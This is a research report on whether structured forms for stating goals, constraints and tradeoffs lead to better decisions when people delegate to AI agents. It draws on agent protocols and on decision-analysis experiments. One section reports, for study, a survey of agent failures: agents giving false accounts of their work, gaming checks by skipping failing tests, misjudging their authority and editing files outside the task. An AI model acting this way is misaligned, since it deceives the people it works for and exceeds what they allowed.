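# Do structured objective-elicitation forms improve the decisions people delegate to AI?

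## What objective-elicitation forms are and what would count as an improvement

An objective-elicitation form is a fixed set of fields or questions that a person completes before someone else makes a decision for them. Medicine, finance and software engineering each have long-standing versions. Such forms are now also used with AI agents, systems that carry out a request by taking actions such as buying, negotiating or writing code. It is an open question whether filling one in leads to a better decision than typing a sentence or two.

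The principal is the person who hands over a decision, and the delegate is the human or AI system that makes it for them. Suppose a principal tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight to some city, and the agent buys a ticket with a very long layover. The agent followed the instruction, but the principal had at least two objectives, meaning things they wanted more or less of in the outcome. They wanted a low price and a short journey, and they stated only the price. They may also have had a constraint, a limit that any acceptable outcome must respect, such as landing before a meeting. And they had a tradeoff in mind, or could have worked one out. In this case, the tradeoff is how much extra they would pay for a shorter journey. An agent that knows both objectives but not the tradeoff still cannot choose between a cheap, slow flight and a faster, more expensive one.

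"The cheapest flight" is a free-text prompt, an instruction in ordinary language with no set fields. A vaguer prompt, such as "book me a flight," is underspecified, meaning that it omits requirements that matter and so fits several conflicting results. An elicitation form is supposed to catch the faults in both prompts by asking about things the principal would not have thought to type.

### Two forms now in use

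The Model Context Protocol is a standard that lets AI applications call outside tools such as booking services. *Elicitation* (2026), which is part of the standard, sets out how a tool can request missing information from the user. The tool responds to the application's call with a request for input instead of a result, and the application shows the user a message and a form. The user can accept, decline or cancel. If the user accepts, the application repeats the call with the answers attached.

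The tool's developer can use four types of field: text, numbers, yes/no boxes, and pick-lists that allow one or several answers. The developer can require a text field to contain a date or an email address, and can set a minimum and maximum for a number field. Fields cannot be nested inside one another, a restriction meant to keep the forms simple for users.

None of those field types is meant for tradeoffs. A developer could put one into a number field ("how much would you pay to avoid an overnight wait?"), but no rule or template prompts them to. In the Model Context Protocol's own sample form for a travel-booking tool, the user confirms a Barcelona holiday at $3,000, picks a window or aisle seat, picks a room by its view, and can add travel insurance for $150. The insurance box comes nearest to a tradeoff, since ticking it shows that the user would give up $150 for cover. The form has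 no field for weighing the fare against hours in transit, and the package price is already set when the form appears. The insurance box defaults to "no," and the specification recommends that applications pre-fill such defaults, so a user who skims past the box submits the developer's answer.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is instead designed to give a merchant proof that a human authorized an agent's purchase. Version 0.1 included an "intent mandate" for purchases made while the user is away. The shopping agent drafts the mandate from the user's request, and the user signs it cryptographically. It may contain the identities of the buyer and seller, the permitted payment methods, data for fraud checks, a product description, the agent's plain-language restatement of the request, and an expiry time.

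The sample mandate in Agent Payments Protocol's *A2A Extension for AP2* is for "some cool red shoes in my size," but it gives neither the size nor a price. The fields for merchants and product codes are blank. The shoes must be refundable, the mandate has an expiry date, and the user need not confirm the final cart. The price may have been left out deliberately. Chiao, a blogger, reproduces a prompt for an AP2 shopping agent that tells it to keep the user's price guidance out of the mandate and use it only to filter recommendations. The agent must also warn the user that the merchant will see the mandate, so the rule is presumably meant to keep merchants from setting a price close to the buyer's maximum.

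The Agent Payments Protocol drops the intent mandate in version 0.2, which the vendor Eco dates to April 2026. Under *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the user approves constraints called open mandates, one for the goods and another for the payment. The agent may then complete a purchase that satisfies them.

| Form | Who fills it in | What it can record | Field for a tradeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
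| Model Context Protocol elicitation | The user, in fields the tool's developer chose | Text, numbers, yes/no answers, choices from a list | None |
| Agent Payments Protocol 0.1, sample intent mandate | The agent drafts it, the user signs | Description in ordinary language, merchants, product codes, refundability, expiry, whether the user must confirm the cart | None |
| Agent Payments Protocol 0.2, open checkout mandate | The agent drafts it, the user approves | Allowed merchants, acceptable items, quantities | None |
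| Agent Payments Protocol 0.2, open payment mandate | The agent drafts it, the user approves | Price range, total budget, allowed payees, payment methods and providers, dates, repeat purchases, link to the checkout mandate | None |

Each constraint in Agent Payments Protocol's *Payment Mandate* is a test that a purchase passes or fails. The flight with the long layover passes a price ceiling. The protocol's documentation gives an example mandate that accepts either a red or a blue pair of shoes, without recording which the buyer prefers. It also mentions a user who wants two concert tickets near the main stage for no more than $1,000. The price limit fits in a field, but closeness to the stage does not unless someone lists the acceptable seats one by one. Developers may define new constraint types with their own evaluation procedures, so one could write a test that scores fare and travel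 time together. That test would still only pass or fail each flight, so it would not determine which of the passing flights the agent should buy.

A well-chosen limit can stand in for a tradeoff. "No overnight layovers" would have prevented the bad flight purchase. But the principal sets the limit before seeing the available options. If the only flight without an overnight layover is very expensive, the limit forces a bad purchase or none at all.

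How the agent works out what the user wants is also outside the scope of the AP2 specification. AP2 is closer to a way of recording permission than to an interview, and the user's role is to check the agent's understanding.

### What users report going wrong

A form that collects missing goals is most useful if missing goals cause many delegation failures. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, October 2026) offers the closest thing to a count. It draws on 163,487 posts from January 2025 to June 2026 in eight Reddit communities, some centered on coding and others on AI agents more broadly. The researchers defined a delegation failure as an agent departing from the user's expectations for how it should carry out the task. They drafted categories by hand from 120 posts, used a language model to look for categories they had missed, and then had a model label the whole collection.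 The model found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts, and the researchers sorted these failures into 23 categories and seven groups. Measured against human labels, the classifier had a precision of 0.95 but missed about a third of the cases (recall of 0.66).

In the largest group, 29.0% of the failures, agents did not know when to stop or wasted time and money. Agents departed from instructions or agreed plans in 26.8%, gave false accounts of what they did or could do in 17.3%, and misjudged how much authority they had in 15.7%. Flattery, overconfidence and similar social failures make up 6.8%, leaks of information 2.5%, and "deceptive optimization," where the agent passes a check without achieving its purpose, 1.9%.

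None of the 23 categories is for goals the user never stated, so the study doesn't show how many failures involved such goals. The two closest categories are "planning failure" and "deceptive optimization". Planning failure (1.8%) includes plans that omit objectives or reframe the goal, but also plans that are merely too complicated. Deceptive optimization can exploit a gap in the instructions, but an agent that skips failing tests to make them "pass" has probably understood the goal. Other categories may also include failures to meet unstated expectations. An agent that edits files outside the task (7.5%) or spends far more than the job warrants (9.1%) may have broken a limit the user never stated. The flight purchase might not have been counted, because Mittal and colleagues told the classifier to ignore poor outcomes that the agent's behavior did not cause and to leave out doubtful cases.

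In 13.0% of the failures, the agent ignored an explicit instruction. Because the principal had already stated the requirement, a form would help in these cases only if the agent were more likely to follow it in a labeled field than in a sentence.

These percentages describe what people post about, not how often things go wrong. In July and August 2026, the same team surveyed 73 experienced agent users, who each read short scenarios for five of the categories. How often people had experienced a category was unrelated to how often it appeared in the Reddit posts (a rank correlation of 0.03). When participants were asked what longer-term changes they would make after a failure, the most common answer, at 36%, was to change the agent's instructions. Many users therefore already do informally what a form would have them do at the start. The team did not test whether the new instructions worked.

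### What has to go right

For a form to improve the flight purchase, the principal must know that journey time matters to them, and someone who has never sat through a long layover may not. The principal must also state this preference, which requires the form to have a field for it and the principal to give that field some thought. Finally, they must weigh the preference correctly. A principal who rates speed "very important" in the abstract, but would balk at the higher fare for a faster flight, has misinformed the delegate.

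The principal does not control the rest. The delegate has to understand the answer, and a "short journey" could mean time in the air or time from door to door. It also has to use the answer when it chooses, which agents sometimes fail to do, as the 13.0% figure shows. Finally, the answer must still hold when the delegate acts. A mandate to buy a ticket once the price drops may wait for weeks, and in that time the meeting the trip is for may move to another day. AP2's blunt remedy is to set expiry times, and its current version advises the shortest period that lets the agent finish.

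A form can look sound at every step and still fail often, because the chances of failure at each step compound. If each of the six conditions (know, state, weigh, understand, use, still hold) were met nine times in ten, independently of the others, all six would be met only about 53% of the time (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53). This number is only an illustration, since real conditions are not independent and a partly wrong answer can still help.

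Even when all six are met, the form adds nothing if the agent would have guessed the answer anyway. Most travelers dislike long layovers, and a capable agent may know that without asking. The gain should come mainly from preferences that are unusual, private, or dependent on facts the agent cannot see.

### Measures and comparisons

The most direct measure of a better decision is the match rate, the share of decisions in which the delegate chooses what the principal would have chosen. Researchers measure it by having the principal choose from the same options without seeing the delegate's pick. This compares the principal's stated preference (what they wrote on the form) with their revealed preference (what they choose). The match rate treats the principal's choice as correct, though it may be wrong. If the principal would also have overlooked a bad layover, an agent that buys that ticket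 counts as a match. A simple match rate also gives small and disastrous errors equal weight.

Task success measures whether the result meets the brief. If the brief asked only for the cheapest ticket, then buying it counts as a complete success even if it has a long layover. A longer form produces a brief with more requirements, so measured success can fall as fields are added, even while the decisions get better.

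Measuring regret after the principal has lived with the result can reveal objectives that nobody stated. But regret takes time to collect and depends partly on luck, since a principal may regret a well-chosen flight that the airline later cancels. Regret can also differ from task success. Mittal and colleagues cite work by Pochampally, An and Chen, who found that users often regretted delegating when an agent overstepped its authority, even if they rated the output a success.

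Confidence, or how sure the principal is that the delegate will choose well, is informative only alongside one of the other measures. A form that raises confidence without changing the match rate may do harm, because the principal will check the delegate's choices less. Time and cost include the minutes spent on the form, the agent's running costs and fixing any mistakes afterward. A small gain in match rate could justify ten minutes of questions before buying a house, but hardly any before buying socks.

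Satisfaction with the form measures what answering it was like, so it belongs to none of these. A thorough form can leave people feeling well understood before the delegate has decided anything, and afterward they rarely see what else it could have chosen, such as a better flight. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (Shome, Krishnan and Das, 2026) reports on 31 people new to agents who used two commercial ones for tasks such as planning a three-day holiday with flights and lodging. The participants were generally impressed and mostly finished the tasks, which the researchers had chosen for being simple, but they struggled with agents that assumed trust without earning it and sent too many messages. Because the study aimed to find usability problems, it had no comparison group working without an agent, so it cannot show whether anyone got a better holiday. In the survey by Mittal and colleagues,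 people expected the failures they rated most serious to be the hardest to notice, and a satisfaction score taken at the end of a task will tend to miss those failures.

A form should be compared with four alternatives. The first is the bare task with no further instructions, where the delegate relies on what people usually want. This comparison shows how much the form adds to the delegate's guesses. The second is free text, which is the realistic comparison because most people use it now. A fair test gives both groups the same amount of time, since otherwise the form may do better only because it made people think for longer. The third is to have the principal choose among a few sample flights, so that the delegate can infer the tradeoff without anyone having to put a number on it. The fourth is for the delegate to ask questions during the work, once it knows what is available.

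A Model Context Protocol form has fixed fields and appears in the middle of the task, so a study that compares it with a free-text prompt written at the start changes both format and timing. Separating their effects requires four groups: fixed fields before the work, fixed fields during it, open questions before it, and open questions during it.

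## What people leave out when they list their objectives

Principals can put an objective on a form only if they think of it. Decision analysts have found in experiments that, without help, most people miss about half of the objectives they later call relevant.

### Value-focused thinking

Much of this research builds on value-focused thinking, a method Ralph Keeney of Duke University set out in a 1992 book. The method has people begin with what they want, whereas they usually begin by asking which of the available options is best. Keeney (2021) advises managers to define the decision, identify the complete set of objectives it should achieve, and create a range of good alternatives. For example, a traveler who starts from a flight-search page will probably think about fares and departure times, because those are on the page. If the same traveler started from the purpose of the trip, they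 might write "be rested for the meeting," which could lead to an option the search would not have turned up, such as flying the evening before.

The method also separates fundamental objectives, which the person wants for their own sake in the decision at hand, from means objectives, which matter only because they help achieve something else. The same stated objective can be either type, since one student may want to learn more in order to earn a higher salary while another simply enjoys knowing things. An analyst finds out which type it is by asking why the objective is important.

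Means objectives help people think up options, but they distort comparisons between options because the same concern gets counted more than once. Suppose a principal lists a low fare, no layover, a short journey and an early arrival, and an agent counts how many of these each flight satisfies. If the last three matter only because the principal wants to be rested, a fast, expensive flight beats a slow, cheap one by three to one, even though each flight serves one of the principal's two concerns.

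### How much people leave out

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, tested how complete people's lists are. In each of three studies, business students wrote down all the objectives that mattered to them in a decision from their own lives. They then saw a master list of about 30 possible objectives, ticked the relevant ones, and matched their own entries to the ticked items. Ticked items with no match counted as left out. One broad entry could match several items on the master list.

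| Decision | Students analyzed | Relevant items ticked (average) | Already on the student's own list | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBA program, full-time students | 62 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| MBA program, executive students | 70 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Summer internship | 28 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

According to the paper's summary, people left out "nearly half" of their objectives, but the average in all three studies was slightly more than half. The MBA students had already chosen their schools, while the internship students were still looking. The internship students also had a week to think, a reminder halfway through and encouragement to consult other people, but their lists were no more complete than the MBA students' lists.

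The students often left out objectives that were important to them. Among the full-time students, 71% had left out at least one of the five objectives they ranked highest, and 10% had left out the one they ranked first. For the executive students, those figures were 79% and 35%. On an importance scale from 1 to 9, the internship students gave an average of 7.4 to the objectives they had thought of themselves and 6.8 to those they had missed.

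Keeney had seen something similar at Seagate Software, which Seagate Technology had built from about a dozen acquisitions in the 1990s. He interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each, prompted them with topics such as customers, shareholders and their own careers, and sent each of them a written list to correct. The combined list had 39 specific objectives. The average executive had named 14 of them (36%), and only one had named more than half. The group agreed that the combined list represented what the company wanted. This is weaker evidence than the student studies, because an executive can endorse a colleague's goal for the company without having forgotten one of their own.

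### Whether the master list creates the objectives

If people tick whatever sounds sensible on a master list, they will seem to have forgotten objectives they never had. Bond and colleagues checked for this in several ways. In the internship study, they added a bogus objective, "allows me to mentor other employees," to the list that each student rated. No student had mentioned it, and it averaged only 2.9 out of 9. Everyone also rated "helps me improve my communication skills," which only five students had ticked, and it averaged 4.7. The students were therefore not giving high marks to everything. But 4.7 is fairly high for something that most of them had passed over, so part of the 6.8 for omitted objectives may also reflect a tendency to rate reasonable-sounding items favorably.

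The executive students ranked their top ten objectives a week after the exercise, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had come up with themselves. The objectives they had omitted had an average rank of 5.8, against 5.1 for those they had listed (1 being the most important). Laziness doesn't seem to explain the results either, since the full-time students who wrote the shortest lists did not tick the most new items. If anything, the matching made the students' lists look more complete than they were. For example, one student matched "provides an enjoyable environment" to "helps me make good networking contacts."

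The internship master list has separate items for a better résumé, for attractiveness to full-time employers and for the pride of landing a prestigious internship. A student who wrote "good for my career" and matched it to only one of these would seem to have missed the others, even if the phrase was meant to cover all three. Students could also rate a forgotten objective highly without giving up any pay to get it. The studies are good evidence that people recognize more objectives than they can recall, but weaker evidence that the forgotten ones would have changed a choice.

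Suggestions from an AI model may also change what people care about. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports an experiment in which adults either discussed a dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, or read a fixed text of AI-written considerations. The researchers told the models not to recommend a decision, and their prompt named no values. People who talked with a model still shifted temporarily toward personal concerns, mainly their own advancement, by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations compared with the readers. This is some reason to prefer a fixed checklist to a chat at this stage, although the comparison cannot show whether the fixed text also shifted readers' concerns.

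People also rarely reject an objective that a model offers them. *Just-In-Time Objectives* (2025) describes a system that infers a user's objective from their current work. In 97.8% of 205 cases, users picked one of the inferred objectives instead of writing their own. The inferences may have been good, and most users did rate them as useful, but picking an objective is also less work than writing one.

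### What helps people remember more

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, studied why people leave out objectives and how to reduce these omissions. They first had 94 students list their objectives for buying a poster, showed them a longer list, and asked why they had missed so many. Of the 78 usable answers, 49% described thinking too narrowly ("closed my mind around only a few things") and 36% described thinking too little.

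The team also looked for narrow thinking in the 2008 data by sorting the master-list items into four categories. In one study, students came up with an average of 2.60 objectives in their fullest category and 0.58 in their emptiest. The researchers compared these figures with the 1.84 and 1.36 they would expect if categories made no difference. But they ranked each student's categories by the number of objectives the student produced in them, so the fullest would beat the average even if objectives came to mind at random. Drawing 6 objectives at random from 14, spread about evenly over four categories, gives roughly 2.5 in the fullest and 0.6 in the emptiest. The data are therefore little help in judging whether the students thought narrowly, and the case that they did rests mostly on what they said about themselves.

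Three experiments then tested remedies, and giving people sample objectives did not work. In that test, 158 MBA students listed their objectives for choosing a program, and some of them were given a list with four examples already filled in. After an adjustment for those examples, this group listed 10.45 objectives, not reliably more than the 9.2 listed by students who started with a blank page. They also later ticked more objectives that they had left off their own lists, 10.8 against 7.9. Memory researchers call this part-list cueing, where seeing some items makes the rest harder to recall. Three of the four examples were about reputation or ranking, so a more varied set might have interfered less with recall.

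Category headings had mixed results. In the same experiment, students who wrote under headings such as "professional benefits" and "personal costs" listed 12.7 objectives, but they missed as many master-list items as students with a blank page (7.9). They seem to have described the same concerns in more detail. Headings seemed to work better as a second step. Twenty doctoral students choosing a dissertation topic listed 7.25 objectives unaided and added 4.5 more after seeing headings. Their coverage of the master list rose from 9.6 items to 12.5, out of about 22 that they considered relevant. No comparison group got a second try without headings, so much of the gain may have come from the second try itself.

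In the final experiment, 295 students listed an average of 6.4 objectives for choosing an internship, then each received one of six requests to try again. Five of the requests began with a warning that people usually list fewer than half of their important objectives at first, and that the ones they miss matter just as much.

| Request | Warning | Objectives added (average) | Students who added any |
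|---|---|---|---|
| Review the list and add any you missed | No | 0.55 | 20% |
| Add any more | Yes | 2.77 | 88% |
| Add at least three | Yes | 3.08 | 87% |
| Add at least six | Yes | 3.90 | 94% |
| Add at least nine | Yes | 4.87 | 87% |
| Add any more, under four headings | Yes | 3.56 | 81% |

The warning made the largest difference. Students also produced more objectives when given a higher target, though those asked for nine produced about five. Headings had no reliable effect beyond that of the warning. The students rated their additions about as highly as their original entries (7.23 and 7.28), so they were not just padding their lists.

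These figures count lines written, and the other two experiments show that more lines do not always mean more coverage. The doctoral students' 4.5 extra lines covered only 2.9 new items, and the MBA students' extra lines under headings covered no new items. The internship students were also completing an assignment for a course on decision making, so they may have been more patient than someone buying a plane ticket.

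A later field test, *Enhancing the elicitation of diverse decision objectives for public planning* (Haag, Zürcher and Lienert, 2019), surveyed 71 people with a stake in five Swiss wastewater projects. Unaided, they named an average of 3.3 objectives. Headings and imagining someone else's perspective didn't help much, but with a master list they reached 12. Their unaided objectives fell into an average of 2.9 different categories, so they had stopped early rather than getting stuck on one topic.

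### What this means for a form

Bond and colleagues recommend that people write their own list first, then try to roughly double it, and look at a master list only at the end. A travel form built this way would open with an empty box. If the principal entered three objectives, the form would display a note that most people leave out about half, with a prompt for three more. A checklist with items such as total travel time, sleep, luggage and the freedom to change plans would appear only after that. A "why does this matter?" field next to each chosen item would help the delegate separate ends from means.

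Many real forms, such as those in the Model Context Protocol, open with fields the developer chose. If those fields cover only fare, date and seat, they may fail as the sample objectives did. An "anything else?" box at the end is similar to the request after which four out of five students added nothing.

In the wastewater projects, Haag and colleagues found that five to nine people were enough to produce the full set of 30 to 38 objectives for each decision. A developer could therefore build a decent travel checklist from a handful of interviews and reuse it for every customer.

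An AI model could also draft the checklist. Simon and Siebert, in *ChatGPT vs. Experts*, compared AI-written objectives for six organizational and policy decisions with lists that decision analysts had published. They scored the AI lists from 1 to 7 on nine properties. The median scores were 6.25 for being understandable, 2.75 for completeness and 2 for conciseness. A list for evacuating large buildings had 20 objectives but omitted the risk to rescuers. Many entries were means to other objectives, even when the prompt asked for fundamental objectives only. Keeney, who reviewed the evacuation lists, judged them "better than most individuals could create" but unfit for a careful analysis. The scores probably understate what current models can do, because the lists came from GPT-4o Mini, which is far behind them. Redundancy also matters less in a checklist than in a formal analysis, because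 the principal will leave most items unticked.

### Whether longer lists lead to better decisions

Bond and colleagues wrote in 2008 that they had no direct evidence that incomplete lists lead to worse decisions. The most encouraging results since then concern the alternatives people come up with. *Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives* (Siebert and Keeney, 2015) reports five studies. In the first, people identified less than half of their alternatives, and the ones they missed were as good on average as the ones they found. In the other four, prompting people with objectives increased both the number and the quality of their alternatives. According to *Can Novices Create Alternatives of the Same Quality as Experts?*, such prompts can substitute for experience in some decisions, partly because people consider more objectives while they look for alternatives.

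How much of that carries over to an AI agent depends on the task. If the task is to book a flight, the agent can retrieve every flight on the route, so a longer list of objectives will mostly help it choose among them. If the task is to plan a holiday or get a team to a meeting, nobody has a complete list of options, and an extra objective can suggest a new option.

Arvai, Gregory and McDaniels (2001), in *Testing a Structured Decision Approach*, had fourteen groups discuss how to manage the risks that hydroelectric dams pose to salmon. Six groups held conventional workshops that started from the alternatives, and eight held workshops that started from values. The value-focused groups made more thoughtful and better-informed decisions. But their workshops also helped people confront tradeoffs, so the improvement may not have come from listing objectives. Thoughtful, well-informed deliberation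 also does not guarantee a choice that serves the participants better.

Medical trials come closer to measuring the choice itself. *Clarifying Values* (Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues, 2021) pooled randomized trials of exercises that help patients work out what matters to them. In the 11 trials with usable data, these exercises reduced the share of people whose choice conflicted with their stated values by 4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2 to 6). The best results came from exercises in which patients rate what matters and a model calculates how well each option fits. Exercises based on pros and cons, the closest to simply listing objectives, made no difference in either of the two trials that measured this. Many of the trials used hypothetical decisions. The measure also compares choices only with the values patients stated, so someone who forgets an objective can make a choice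 that ignores it and still count as a success.

People may not notice the benefit either. *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid* (Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues, 2024) tested an exercise in which people rate sets of treatment features, with later sets depending on earlier answers. The exercise brought people's choices closer to their values, but it didn't make them feel clearer about those values or less conflicted. A designer who relied on user feedback might have dropped it.

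The nearest evidence on AI comes from *Just-In-Time Objectives*, in which people compared the work of a model given an inferred objective with that of a baseline model. They preferred the first model's feedback 66.1% of the time and its tool designs 66.3% of the time. This shows that having an objective helps, but it doesn't show whether listing more objectives or writing them oneself does.

Some evidence suggests that spelling things out can also do harm. In *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991), 49 students judged strawberry jams, and those who first analyzed their reasons agreed less with expert ratings than those who did not. Among 243 students choosing college courses, both analyzing reasons and rating every attribute of every course moved choices away from expert opinion. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) argue that people left to themselves often form satisfactory preferences,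 and that looking for reasons can change those preferences for the worse. Expert opinion is a questionable standard for someone else's taste in jam, but the results are still a reason for caution with forms about food, art or clothes. There, the principal may do better to show the delegate a few things they like.

A long list can also make the important items easy to miss. Gregory, who worked on the salmon study, argues that environmental consultations substitute quantity for quality when they collect long lists of undifferentiated concerns. Bond and colleagues do not expect people to use every objective for every purpose. In their illustration, someone with 30 objectives might use 19 to think up options, 8 to screen out the poor ones, and 5 to compare those that remain.

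## Why tradeoffs are hard to state as weights

A principal who has listed every objective still has to tell the delegate how to choose when no option is best on all of them. The obvious way to do this on a form is with weights, such as "price 70%, journey time 30%." A weight has a narrower meaning in the formula that uses it than general importance, so a principal who sets weights by importance alone can end up asking for a flight they would never choose.

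### The additive model

Decision analysts usually put weights into an additive value model. The model gives each option a score on each objective, multiplies the score by the objective's weight, and adds up the results:

V(x) = Σ wᵢ vᵢ(xᵢ), where Σ wᵢ = 1

Here x is an option, such as a particular flight, and xᵢ is its performance on objective i, such as a fare of $1,200. The function vᵢ converts that performance to a value from 0 (the worst level under consideration) to 1 (the best), and wᵢ is the objective's weight. The delegate picks the option with the highest V. *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives* (Parnell and Trainor, 2009) describes this as the most common model for decisions with several objectives. The US Army used such a model to score about 100 installations for the 2005 base closures.

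The value of an improvement can depend on the starting level. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written mainly for the UK public sector, describes a crisis response service where raising capacity from 80 to 100 calls an hour adds 50 points of value out of 100, but raising it from 180 to 200 adds only about 10. To draw a curve of value against capacity, an analyst asks which level is halfway in value between the worst and the best, then repeats the question for each half. The same method works for travel time. If a traveler would be as pleased to go from 40 hours down to 34 as from 34 down to 22, the midpoint is 34 hours.

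The weighted model is valid only if the tradeoff between any two objectives stays the same whatever the level of a third, a condition called mutual preferential independence. Choices between flights can easily violate this condition. Someone might pay $200 to avoid five hours in an airport chair but almost nothing to avoid five hours in a hotel room included with the ticket, so their tradeoff between money and time depends on comfort. The Government Analysis Function tells analysts to watch for people who won't give a judgment because "it depends" on something else, and to redefine the objectives when that happens. When a principal fills in a number field on a form, nobody is there to notice the hesitation, and the principal will probably just enter a number.

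Adding up scores also lets a very good result on one objective make up for a terrible one on another. A flight that lands after the meeting could still get the highest total because it is cheap. Analysts deal with this by setting minimum levels and removing any option that falls short before scoring the rest, so constraints are still useful in a form that asks for weights.

### Swing weighting

In the additive model, a weight measures how much it is worth to go from the worst level to the best on one objective, compared with doing the same on the others. Analysts call each of these moves a swing. Suppose the available fares run from $900 to $1,500 and the journeys from 22 to 40 hours. Swing weighting then works like this:

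1. The principal imagines a flight with the worst level of everything, which costs $1,500 and takes 40 hours.
2. They decide which one thing they would change first if they could move it all the way to its best level. Say they would rather cut the journey to 22 hours than cut the fare to $900.
3. That swing gets 100 points.
4. They rate the other swing against it. If saving $600 is worth 80% as much to them as saving 18 hours, price gets 80 points.
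5. They divide each score by the total. Price gets 80/180, or 0.44, and time gets 100/180, or 0.56.

Suppose flight A costs $900 and takes 40 hours, while flight B costs $1,200 and takes 24 hours. If value changes linearly with price and time, A scores 1 on price and 0 on time. B scores 0.5 on price, because its fare is halfway along the range, and 0.89 on time, because it saves 16 of the possible 18 hours.

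| How the principal set the weights | Price weight | Time weight | Flight A | Flight B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Price is what matters most" | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.62 | A |
| Swing scores of 80 and 100 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.72 | B |

The same person could easily give both sets of answers. The choice flips at a price weight of 0.64, where w = 0.5w + 0.89(1 − w), so the principal's stated weight can be imprecise as long as it falls on the correct side of 0.64.

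The weights are easier to understand when converted to dollars per hour. B costs $300 more than A and saves 16 hours, which is $18.75 per hour saved, so anyone who values an hour of travel at more than that should take B. The 70/30 weights spread 0.70 over $600 and 0.30 over 18 hours, which implies a value of about $14 an hour. The swing weights imply about $42. A principal who writes 70/30 probably means that they care about money, not that they have decided their time is worth $14 an hour.

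### Why the price weight depends on the fares

Suppose the $1,500 flight sells out and the most expensive one left costs $1,200, which reduces the price swing from $600 to $300. The principal's tradeoff between dollars and hours hasn't changed, so the swing is now worth 40 points instead of 80, and the price weight has to fall from 0.44 to 40/140, or 0.29. B still scores higher, 0.63 to 0.29.

If the weights stay the same when the $1,500 flight is removed, each dollar counts twice as much. For example, a principal who gave price and time equal weights under the original range valued an hour at about $33. At that rate they should prefer B, and B scores higher, 0.69 to 0.50. Without the $1,500 flight, the same weights put A ahead, 0.50 to 0.44, although neither A nor B has changed.

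A human analyst who can see all the options can elicit weights that fit their range by asking the right question. This is harder for a form, because the principal usually fills it in before anyone has searched for flights. If an AI agent then rescales fares to fit whatever its search returns, the meaning of the principal's weights will change with every search. The form could avoid this by storing the ranges the weights were based on, or by asking for the exchange rate directly ("How much more would you pay to arrive ten hours sooner?"). But people's answers to such questions tend to change too little with the amount on offer. Someone who would pay $200 to save ten hours may offer $150 to save five.

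### How badly people misjudge ranges

Parnell and Trainor found that students said they understood swing weights and then went back to weighting by importance, especially for measures they thought they knew well. Experiments show the same habit, which researchers measure with a range sensitivity index. The index is 0 if people don't change their weights when a measure's range changes and 1 if they adjust them as much as the additive model requires.

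Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, compared three ways of asking people for weights, scoring each by how much people adjusted their weights to the ranges of the objectives. Direct questions about importance scored 0.12, meaning people hardly adjusted. Swing weighting scored 0.62, and tradeoff questions, in which people change one option until it is exactly as good as another, scored between 0.63 and 0.78. Fischer argues that people take ranges into account to the extent that the question makes them compare a gain on one objective with a gain on another. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, found scores from 0.17 to 0.75, averaging 0.34.

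People who adjust their weights may not adjust them enough. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) describes a choice among three cars priced at $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. The buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and splits the rest evenly among fuel economy, performance and style. The most expensive car, an Accord, is the best on all three of those. But the price scale covers only the $200 between the cheapest and most expensive cars, so the cheapest, a Cavalier, scores 10 out of 10 for price, the Accord scores 0, and the Cavalier wins easily. If the buyer adjusts the weights with a sensitivity of 0.62, the Cavalier still wins, by 5.07 to 4.94. The Accord wins only if the sensitivity is above 0.62, which Monat considers rare.

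Monat proposes a fixed scale, so that people don't have to adjust their weights to the options on offer. Each buyer draws on experience to name an excellent price and a terrible one, and the scale runs between those two prices regardless of which cars are for sale. Buyers then state importance weights as usual. Monat tested this on 42 students and staff with a similar set of cars, and the method ranked the Accord first and the Cavalier last for all of them. Swing weights still ranked the Accord first for 41 of the 42, but put the Cavalier ahead of the middle car, a Saturn, for six. Two-thirds of the group preferred giving importance weights.

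This would suit a form that people complete before a search, since they can use it without knowing the options, but the evidence for it is thin. Monat designed the choices to expose the weakness of swing weights, and the swing weights still picked the "right" car 98% of the time. The six people who preferred the Cavalier to the Saturn were not obviously wrong, since the Saturn cost $100 more for one extra mile per gallon and one extra point of style. Von Nitzsch and Weber had also tried weights based on the range people intuitively had in mind, and found them no better than weights for a specific range. Monat replies that they never asked people to state the range they had in mind.

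### Splitting an objective in two

Weights also depend on how finely a form divides the objectives. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, gave people the same three objectives split into three, four, five or six attributes. People gave significantly more weight to objectives that were described in more detail, under several weighting methods. Weber and colleagues think that spelling out an objective makes it easier to notice and remember.

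According to *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* (Jacobi and Hobbs, 2007), people start by dividing the weight equally among the items they see and then adjust too little. In the extreme case, a traveler who doesn't adjust at all and sees "price" and "journey time" puts 0.50 on price and gets flight B. If the form instead lists "fare," "baggage fees" and "journey time," the same traveler puts a total of 0.67 on price and gets flight A, which wins when price has a weight above 0.64.

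Some people give an objective total weight in proportion to the number of parts it is divided into. In a weighting exercise about how to regulate a lake and river system, nearly all the local residents did this, even though researchers had tried to remove the bias through instruction and training. Most of the students avoided it.

Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, object that many earlier studies averaged weights across large groups. Averages tend toward even weights, so they can show a bias that few individuals have. In an experiment reported in *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees*, splitting an objective raised its weight for some people and lowered it for others. The paper's explanation is that people's numbers mostly reflect how they rank the objectives, and contain little information about how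 much the objectives differ in importance. If that's right, the numbers on a form contain less information than they appear to, whether splitting an objective raises or lowers its weight.

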